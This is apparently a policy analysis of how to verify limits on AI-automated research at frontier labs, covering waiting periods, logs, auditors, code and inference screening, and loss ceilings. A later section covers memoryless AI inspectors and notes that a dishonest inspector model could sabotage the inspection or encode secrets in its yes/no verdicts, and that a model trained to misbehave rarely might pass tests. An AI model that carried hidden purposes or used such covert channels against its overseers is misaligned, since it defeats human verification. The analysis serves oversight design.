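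Suppose model M6 finished training on 1 March and has a 60-day wait. On 20 March, the log records that a researcher's access key sent 50,000 tokens to M5, the previous model, which then launched an experiment. That is allowed, but if the log lists M6 instead, the auditor has found a possible breach and can read the transcript to see what M6 was doing.

But the developer writes the log, so a model-identity check has to confirm that M5 gave the answers. The server could compute a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them, but the verifier would have to trust the server. Recomputation, in which an auditor reruns logged requests on the registered copy of M5 and compares the answers, is a stronger check. If 1% of the requests labelled M5 had actually gone to M6, an auditor who reran 300 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor has to allow for rounding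 differences, but the allowance must be small enough to distinguish M5 from a slightly newer checkpoint. The auditor also can't rerun requests without their transcripts, so the agreement would have to require the developer to keep transcripts of all internal research.

With an approved-model list, the developer could block forbidden requests instead of finding them later. Servers for research staff and agents would load only weights whose fingerprints were on the list, and the developer would add M6 on 30 April, when its wait ended. This would work well for a company that only used finished models, but a company that also develops them has to run unlisted models constantly, because researchers test each new checkpoint. It would need separate testing servers, with their own rules on what the models could do.

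Reinforcement learning makes this separation especially hard, because some of the newest model's training tasks could be real research problems, such as speeding up the company's own training code. The developer could then keep the best solutions and describe all of this as training M6, which the rule allows. An inspector would have to examine the tasks and trace what happened to the solutions.

A list of fingerprints also doesn't stop the developer from making M5 more capable with better tools or more inference per task. Compressing M5 to run on cheaper chips changes its fingerprint without making it more capable, so the developer would have to register every compressed version.

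All these checks cover only requests in the log. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a delay on internal deployment also requires verified accounting for all of a company's computing, because the company could otherwise run the barred model on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error in such accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. At a large site, that would still leave enough unaccounted-for chips to run many copies of M6.

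### Which uses count

Some uses of M6 would still be permitted during its wait. Evaluators have to test it, and the company may want it to handle customer service or draft legal documents. Under Anthropic's wording, it could also do safety research that isn't aimed at improving capability, so inspectors would again face experiments with mixed purposes.

Dean and Larsen's definition covers any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely. Amodei, by contrast, gives writing code to filter training data as an example of the "mundane and unremarkable" ways companies have used AI for years. M6 could not write such code during its wait under Dean and Larsen's definition,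 and a law would have to specify whether this is allowed.

A broad definition is easier to check when the new model has few legitimate uses. The parties could limit M6 to a short list of uses for 60 days, such as taking approved tests and serving customers. Inspectors would then look for activity outside the list, without having to judge the purpose of each request. However, this would delay the use of M6 for safety research at a time when a better model might be most helpful.

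Even a short list of permitted uses can allow work that helps the next model. A safety tester might ask M6 to find a flaw in some training code, read the answer and mention the idea to a colleague. No record of chips or models would show that conversation. Customer transcripts are easier to track, because Dean and Larsen's log marks inference whose output the company later uses for training. The developer could also store M6's outputs until the wait was over, so the rule would have to specify whether staff may use them on day 61.

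Customers are another possible loophole. If a developer releases M6 immediately but keeps it from its own researchers, a competitor can buy access and use M6 for its own AI research. Anthropic's pledge binds only Anthropic. Amodei's proposed law appears to cover competitors too, since it concerns what anyone does with the model, but a verifier would need the records of every company that develops frontier models to check compliance. A uniform lag would delay external as well as internal use, so the verifier would have fewer users to check, but customers would also have to wait.

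### How much a wait holds back

METR measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time, and reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the task length would grow over a wait of *w* days by a factor of

2^(w / 110),

since 3.6 months is about 110 days. The last column of the table shows the task length for a permitted model when the newest one can handle 24-hour tasks.

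| Wait | Growth in task length during the wait | Task length for a model that much older |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09-fold | 22 hours |
| 60 days | 1.46-fold | 16 hours |
| 90 days | 1.77-fold | 14 hours |

This describes a developer that updates its models continuously. If a new model arrived only every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave researchers one model behind for half the time, and the newest model would handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as the one they were using. A 14-day wait would leave them behind for only 14 of every 120 days.

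The table doesn't show how much a wait delays progress, because research speed doesn't rise in proportion to task length. Chips for experiments also limit it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose M5 makes researchers three times as productive as they would be without AI, and M6 makes them four times as productive. With the same chips, going back to M5 slows research to (3/4)^0.55 ≈ 85% of its speed with M6. Sixty days at that speed produce as much as 51 days at full speed, so a 60-day wait delays the developer's research by about 9 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by about 2.

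The losses accumulate if every new model has to wait. If each model gave research the same boost, research would be about ten times as fast after 15 models. By then the developer would have lost roughly 130 days with a 60-day wait, or a month with a 14-day wait. These numbers are illustrative, but Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model, a much more detailed simulation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

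The project's own figures are in the same range. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays were about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Both analyses rely on the project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the longer-wait estimates as highly uncertain. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. A developer that split its progress into small, exempt updates would lose less time.

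The value of a wait also depends on how much AI contributes to the acceleration of research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, reasoning that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If Tadepalli is right, temporarily losing the newest model would matter less, and limits on research compute would matter more.

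Even so, restricting internal use may slow progress more than postponing a declared training run. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Because the rest of the research goes on, Lifland's modelling suggests this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. An outside verifier could observe the postponed run much more easily than the 14-day wait, but the wait would delay progress more if Anthropic applied it to every model.

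### Objections to the waiting period

Critics mostly object that the delay is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk, multiplied Anthropic's 14 days by six future generations of models and got 84 days. He made this estimate favourable to Amodei by assuming that no progress happens during a wait. Research would continue on older models, so the true delay would probably be shorter. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had previously written of the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two", and neither the 14-day nor the 60-day wait comes close to that.

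Lifland agrees that the periods are too short but considers the 14-day experiment useful practice. Anthropic would have to decide which uses to forbid and find out whether its systems could enforce the decision. A regulator could learn from the results before imposing a longer wait. The experiment would be much more informative if an outsider checked the logs, because otherwise nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether staff had observed the wait or routinely ignored it.

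A wait also gives evaluators time to test a model before it starts changing the company's research, regardless of how far the wait delays superintelligence. If evaluators need 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, a 14-day wait is too short and a 60-day wait is long enough, provided the model doesn't change during the tests. But tests help only if a bad result has consequences, so Amodei's proposal to let the government block internal use matters as much as the length of the wait.

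Developers could reduce the effect of a wait by saving their hardest problems for M6 and starting thousands of agents on day 61, or by using more compute on M5 in the meantime. The simulations account for continued research on older models, but a verifier would also want to watch for a sudden jump in use when a wait ended. A cap on research compute would limit both tactics. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would gain about a year. In their comparison, elifland and romeo find the two kinds of rule similarly good, with caps perhaps slightly better, and favour combining them if that is politically possible.

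A long wait puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait too. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do. A legally required wait would remove much of the disadvantage among American companies, because the same regulator could demand logs from all of them.

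If only one country made its developers wait before using a new model for AI research, they would still be at a disadvantage to foreign developers. A rival state can't tell from satellites or power readings which of two models a company is using for research, and few governments would let a foreign inspector read the requests sent to the model. Inspectors could in principle confirm which model was used by rerunning the computation in a sealed facility, without seeing the text, but this would not show whether the text was about developing the next model. An international wait would therefore be easiest to check if it covered nearly every use of a new model, because inspectors could then look for any use at all instead of having to identify research.

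## Inspecting the research itself

Records of chips and models can show a verifier that a permitted model ran an experiment, but someone has to read the plan, the code or the agent's transcript to find out whether the agreement allowed that experiment. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on some kinds of AI research. Some, such as whistleblower programmes and search warrants, are for finding secret projects. Others are for organisations that have declared themselves to the verifier and for chips the verifier already monitors. Inspectors of declared work know where to look, but they have to review an enormous amount of material that its owner wants to keep secret.

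### Seven checks on declared research

| Check | What inspectors examine | What they can find | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | Proposals, before work starts | Plans for forbidden work, and later any work that nobody registered | A good way to predict where research will lead |
| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes, logs of chip use | Contradictions within the records, or between records and products | Assurance that the records are complete |
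| Signed staff attestations | Statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned | A false statement, if other evidence contradicts it | A reason for determined cheats not to lie |
| Resident auditors | Daily work, staff and internal systems | Forbidden or unexplained projects | Enough qualified auditors, and a right to stay |
| AI-assisted code review | All research and production code, possibly also experiment logs and documents | Code that implements a forbidden method | Proof that the review covered the right code, and AI reviewers that both sides trust |
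| Screening of inference content | Prompts, tool use and model outputs | AI systems working on forbidden research | Proof that the screening covers nearly all relevant chips |
| Review of training for new methods | Training code on monitored chips | Relevant methods that were not known before | An agreed list of known methods, and a way to verify training data |

The first three checks need little new technology. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it also removes an excuse, because once developers have to register their plans, a forbidden project can go ahead only if the verifier misjudged the plan or somebody deliberately avoided the process. American hospitals and drug companies already submit studies on human subjects for approval, although these reviews are much too slow for AI research. If 1,000 agents each started five experiments a day, the verifier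 would receive 5,000 plans daily. It would have to automate the review or accept one plan for a whole research programme, and a plan that broad would reveal little about any single experiment.

Keeping records and showing them on request is easier for a developer to accept than hosting auditors, but gives weaker evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way, since member states declare relevant activities and let inspectors see facility records. To stop developers from altering past records, a treaty could require them to cryptographically sign each version of their code in a ledger. The ledger would show whether anyone had changed an entry since it was signed, but not whether the developer had left something out.

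Scher suggests that attestations have at least five signatories from different divisions. Attestations are modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations cost almost nothing, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Automation probably weakens them further, because an employee can honestly sign a statement about a project without knowing what its AI agents did.

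### Embedded evaluators

Auditors who work on site can investigate what the records leave unclear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI developers. The closest existing arrangement in AI is the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a developer with access like an employee's.

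In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company host a team of evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. They would examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any commitment to pace AI verifiable, and cited banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such a team, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

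Anthropic started giving a METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

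*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's six-person team uses company equipment and has workspace at Anthropic. In a Japanese report on the arrangement, Akinai (2026) describes the team's access to internal tools as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That is a lot of access for an outsider, though a risk-assessment team doesn't necessarily follow every experiment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can make METR redact sensitive details.

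Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what this kind of access can achieve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Outsiders who had read only the public version would have found it much harder to challenge the company on this.

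The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's work, which is close to what a verifier of automated research would want to know. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR was unsure of it because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

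Better access would not have removed that uncertainty. The same team could probably give a firmer answer to a narrower question, such as whether staff had used a new model for research during Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord concerns AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

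Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
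- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open turning these measures into law, but creates no legal duties itself. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

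In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

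An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's own controls work. None of the four layers limits how much research AI systems may do, so a company could pass its audit while automating research as fast as possible. It could probably also meet the third commitment with an auditor who visited occasionally and had much less access than METR has at Anthropic. The auditors would help a later restraint agreement mainly by giving companies experience with letting outsiders in.

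### Permission and the right to inspect

Anthropic chose METR, agreed to the terms and has made no legally enforceable promise. If Anthropic planned to break a commitment, it could first withdraw METR's access and give a commercial reason. By contrast, a resident inspector at a nuclear plant works for the regulator, and the plant's owner can't remove them.

If a treaty or law guarantees inspectors access, a company's refusal to admit them is evidence against it. The refusal is itself a breach, so the verifier doesn't have to prove what the company was hiding. When access is voluntary, a refusal shows only that the company no longer wants visitors. Inspectors with a right of access can also choose which records to see, which makes it much harder for the company to show them only favorable ones.

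Amodei's proposed law would have to specify who selects and pays the embedded evaluators, which systems they may enter without asking, how quickly the company must answer them, and who decides on redactions. A domestic regulator could receive the full report while the public got a redacted version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. To keep auditors independent, it proposes mandatory disclosure of their financial relationships, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

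Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they considered the highest reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A domestic regulator that could punish false statements might accept the second level, but a rival state worried about deliberate deception would want the fourth.

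Audits also go out of date quickly when research is continuous. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### More code than people can read

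Inspectors with full legal access would still have too little time. Imagine a developer with 1,000 research agents, each of which writes 2,000 lines of code a day. Together they produce 2 million lines. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours gets through 3,200, so reading everything would take

2,000,000 / 3,200 = 625 reviewers.

Reading the code alone would take 625 inspectors, all able to understand frontier AI research. A team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, could read about 1% of it.

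Reading a random 1% would still catch some violations. If the code arrives in changes of 200 lines, the agents make 10,000 changes a day and the six reviewers read 96 of them. Suppose ten changes a day belong to a forbidden project. The team then has about a 9% chance of reading at least one of them on a given day, and about a 94% chance over 30 days. Random reading would therefore probably catch a project that continues for a month but miss one that lasts a day.

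These figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognise a forbidden change when they see one. To tell what a change was for, a reviewer would need to read the plan, the surrounding code and the results, and so would review far fewer changes.

### Letting software read first

Scher thinks that automated checks would be the best way to monitor declared organisations, with people reading only what the software flags. The computing is cheap. At ten tokens a line, 2 million lines are 20 million tokens. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter to process each token, or

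2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

for one day's code. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second assumed earlier for one chip, that is about an hour of chip time. If the reviewing model had to do 100 times as much work, because it read related files and reasoned about them, it would keep about four chips busy all day. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the changes, people would have 100 changes, or 20,000 lines, to check each day. Six reviewers could almost manage that.

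Software companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws in new code, and Scher expects that some could be adapted to look for violations. Assuring an outside inspector that the right review takes place every time is harder, because a developer could submit one version of a program and run another. Fingerprints and recomputation would help, because an inspector could choose past experiments at random and check in a sealed facility that the reviewed code produces the recorded results.

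Screening inference content can catch forbidden work earlier, while an AI system is still developing an idea. A classifier reads the prompts, outputs and agents' tool use, and flags research that the agreement prohibits. Many AI companies already screen their models' use for things like attempted cyberattacks, so they could add AI research fairly easily, but it would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the screening covers everything. The screening can't cover unmonitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Users or the models themselves may also disguise what they are doing, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a flag.

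Screening also intrudes on people who have nothing to do with AI research. The chips that run research agents may serve customers too, whose requests can include medical questions and company secrets. The parties could screen only the developer's internal use, but then they would need another way to make sure its researchers weren't working through customer accounts.

Scher explains why reviewing training code for new methods, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, could hold back even secret projects. A group could develop a method at a small hidden site, but would want a much larger cluster to train a powerful model with it. The largest clusters are hard to hide and would probably be monitored, so the review would keep the group from using the method on them.

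The review could miss improvements in training data, because these may not change the code. Inspectors would have to verify which data the developer used and then decide whether it broke the rules. Existing methods for the first step need more research. A limit on AI-written text would be relatively simple to state, but inspectors would depend on software that can tell such text from human writing.

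### Watching AI researchers instead of people

Having AI systems do so much of the work creates the volume problem, but it also makes closer monitoring acceptable. For human researchers at high-risk organisations, Scher's catalogue includes installing monitoring software on work devices and forbidding personal devices in secure workplaces. Many researchers would resent such measures, and courts in some countries might restrict them. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections.

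The record of research done by AI can also be more complete than the record of human research. A person can think about a problem on a walk and leave no record. An agent's instructions, code and commands pass through the developer's servers as text, and the developer can save all of it. The text may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but it shows which experiments the agent ran.

Monitoring the agents would also expose some people. Human researchers set the agents' goals and discuss results with them, so an inspector who reads everything an agent receives also reads what its supervisors write. With fewer people involved, each supervisor's messages would cover more of the company's plans. A treaty could protect personal messages, but the instructions to agents are probably the most valuable part of the record for an inspector.

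### AI inspectors with no memory

A human inspector who has read a rival's training code can promise to keep it secret but can't forget it, whereas an AI inspector's memory could be erased. The two sides would agree on a model, register its fingerprint and load it into a sealed facility at the developer's site. The developer's systems would send it all the code, experiment logs and agent transcripts. The model would check this material against the rule and release only a verdict, such as "no violation found" or "needs follow-up". The facility would then delete everything the model had read or written, apart from the verdict. Because running a model doesn't change its weights, it would start the next day with no trace of the developer's secrets.

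In Scher's version of code review, too, the software would report only findings relevant to compliance and keep proprietary details from human inspectors. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

Both sides have to trust the inspection, for different reasons. The verifier needs to know that the inspecting model is good at recognising forbidden research, is hard to fool, and isn't trying to sabotage the inspection. The verifier also needs to know that the developer has supplied all the relevant material and hasn't altered the verdict. The developer needs to know that the facility deletes the data, and that the verifier hasn't trained the model to hide the developer's secrets in its verdicts.

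Even short verdicts could carry secrets. If the inspector gave a yes or no on each of 10,000 changes a day, its daily answers would total 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. An important new algorithm may fit in a few lines of code, so a dishonest inspector could encode one in a single day's answers. One yes or no a day for the whole site would carry only 365 bits a year, or about 46 characters. That is much safer for the developer, but after a "yes" the verifier wouldn't know where to look.

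Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it has a hidden purpose, so neither side can settle these doubts by examining the weights. The verifier and the developer could choose a published model that neither of them made and test it together. The verifier could plant violations among innocent code to see how many the model caught, and the developer could check how often it raised false alarms. These tests would measure the model's skill, but a model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances might still pass.

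An inspector that forgot everything would also be worse at its job, because a forbidden project might look innocent in each day's code and become obvious only over several weeks. The parties could let the inspector keep notes inside the facility, encrypted so that opening them required a key from each side, though the developer would then have to trust the encryption for as long as the notes existed.

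When the inspector raises a flag, people will probably want to see the evidence. Without a procedure for this, a developer could dismiss every flag as a mistake, or a verifier could use false alarms to gain access to the code. A small joint team could read only the flagged material on site and take nothing away. Its members would still remember what they read, so the parties might limit how many flags a verifier could pursue each month.

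### What rivals would learn from each other

Inspectors need to read much of the information that a competitor would most like to steal. A research plan shows which ideas a lab's best researchers consider promising, and the results show which of those ideas worked. The verifier could use this knowledge immediately or save it in case the agreement collapsed.

The danger is greater for the leader, which has more secrets to lose. A party that is behind might gain more from inspecting the leader than from the agreement. The leader will therefore prefer checks that reveal little, and the other side may suspect that the leader has something to hide. Between companies, a trusted third party can reduce the problem, but even at Anthropic, which had chosen its nonprofit evaluator, most of the best evidence stayed secret to avoid helping other developers.

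The parties could divide the reading in several ways:

| Who reads the research | What the rival receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's own inspectors | Everything they can remember | The inspected side loses its secrets |
| A few inspectors on site, under strict confidentiality | Findings, and whatever the inspectors remember | A state can ignore its inspectors' promises |
| A neutral evaluator | Conclusions and redacted evidence | The rival has to trust the evaluator's judgement |
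| An AI inspector | A verdict | Both sides have to trust the model and the sealed facility |

A domestic regulator can use the second or third arrangement, because it can punish leaks and isn't competing with the developer. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors and potential buyers, as Brundage and colleagues note. Rival states have no court above them to punish a leak, and neither is likely to accept an evaluator from the other's country as neutral. An AI inspector suits them best in principle, but it is the least developed of the four.

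Governments could also abuse the access at home. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. A system that searches everything researchers write for forbidden AI work could also search it for criticism of the government. An AI inspector with fixed, published instructions would be harder to misuse this way than a team of officials, as long as nobody could secretly change the instructions.

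Delaying inspection is another way to protect secrets. A developer could seal its research records each day, register their digital fingerprints and open the records to the rival's inspectors six months later. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the methods in those records would need about 1.7 times as much compute as current ones, so the rival would gain less from reading them. Researchers would also know that inspectors would eventually read everything. But if the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would roughly triple during the delay, and a cheating party could be well ahead before anyone opened the records.

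## Measuring whether models improve more than declared work explains

A verifier can test a developer's models instead of reading its research. If the models improve faster than the declared compute and methods can explain, the declaration is probably incomplete. Aaron Scher includes this check in his catalogue, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and thinks it is most useful where inspectors can see little of the development, for instance because governments lack the political will to let them in.

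The check suits continuous research because inspectors don't need to know when a project began or which experiment mattered. Thousands of small experiments, better training data and a hidden cluster can all show up as a better model, and inspectors can repeat their tests every month.

Inspectors need to test the developer's best model, released or not. OpenAI's own figures from November 2026 include an internal model that was ahead of anything it had released. Scher points out that the check fails if development is entirely secret, but could work if developers gave inspectors access to models before release. If the developer also registered a fingerprint of each checkpoint and logged internal use, inspectors could identify and test the model its research agents were using.

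### Pretraining loss as a test

The simplest result to measure is pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

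L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.2.

Loss appeals to a verifier because it is fairly predictable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could roughly predict a training run's results from its inputs using "scaling laws", which are formulas fitted to earlier runs. An inspector could use such a formula to calculate the expected loss from a declaration and compare it with the measured loss.

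Suppose a developer's past runs show that ten times the compute lowers loss by 0.05 when the methods stay the same. Its last model had a loss of 0.80. A year later it declares a run with ten times the compute, so the inspector expects 0.75 but measures 0.71. The extra 0.04 is as much as the developer would have gained from

10^(0.04 / 0.05) ≈ 6.3

times more compute. Either it used far more compute than it declared, or its methods became about six times as efficient.

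Whether this factor of 6.3 is suspicious depends on how much improvement was normal. If algorithms ordinarily become 3 times as efficient each year, a factor of about 2 remains unexplained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate concerns test scores rather than loss, but an inspector who used it here would find almost nothing left to explain. The check is much more sensitive under an agreement that bans research on better algorithms, because the expected improvement is then close to zero and the whole factor of 6.3 needs an explanation.

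A verifier cares about what a model can do, so predicting its loss is not enough. Scher writes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect a model's abilities. When OpenAI published its models' losses alongside their capabilities, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

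### The ceiling OpenAI proposed

Along with those figures, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The essay, published on 22 November, gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, a disadvantage that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought was worth accepting.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has used a test made from internal code that it keeps out of training and knows is not on the public internet. This matters because a model that has already seen the test can do well by remembering it. Staff quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5* called the internal code their best held-out test.

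| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities" expected |

Small differences in loss matter because they apply to every token. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. Over 100 tokens of code, the better model assigns the actual text a probability about ten billion times as high.

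Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. An inspector would have to check both whether a developer had crossed a limit and whether it had reached the milestone, which is much harder to measure. Until the parties define the milestone, they won't know when a developer may go past a limit.

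The first limit might come up quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

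That acceleration is also a gain that needs explaining. OpenAI could have used much more compute, found better methods, or both, and the published chart doesn't show which because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead, which is the comparison an inspector would make. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a review of the reactions, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small.

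A large advantage of a loss ceiling over a cap on training compute is that it does not weaken when pretraining methods improve, because better algorithms lower the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A developer can also measure loss throughout a run and stop before crossing the ceiling.

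OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet include anyone to do the checking. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that they name no outside verifier or government overseer in their essay.

### Kaplan's reply

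On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an internal index that combines many tests of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists its scores for four OpenAI models next to their losses:

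| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses but differ by 15.5 points, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A ceiling at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

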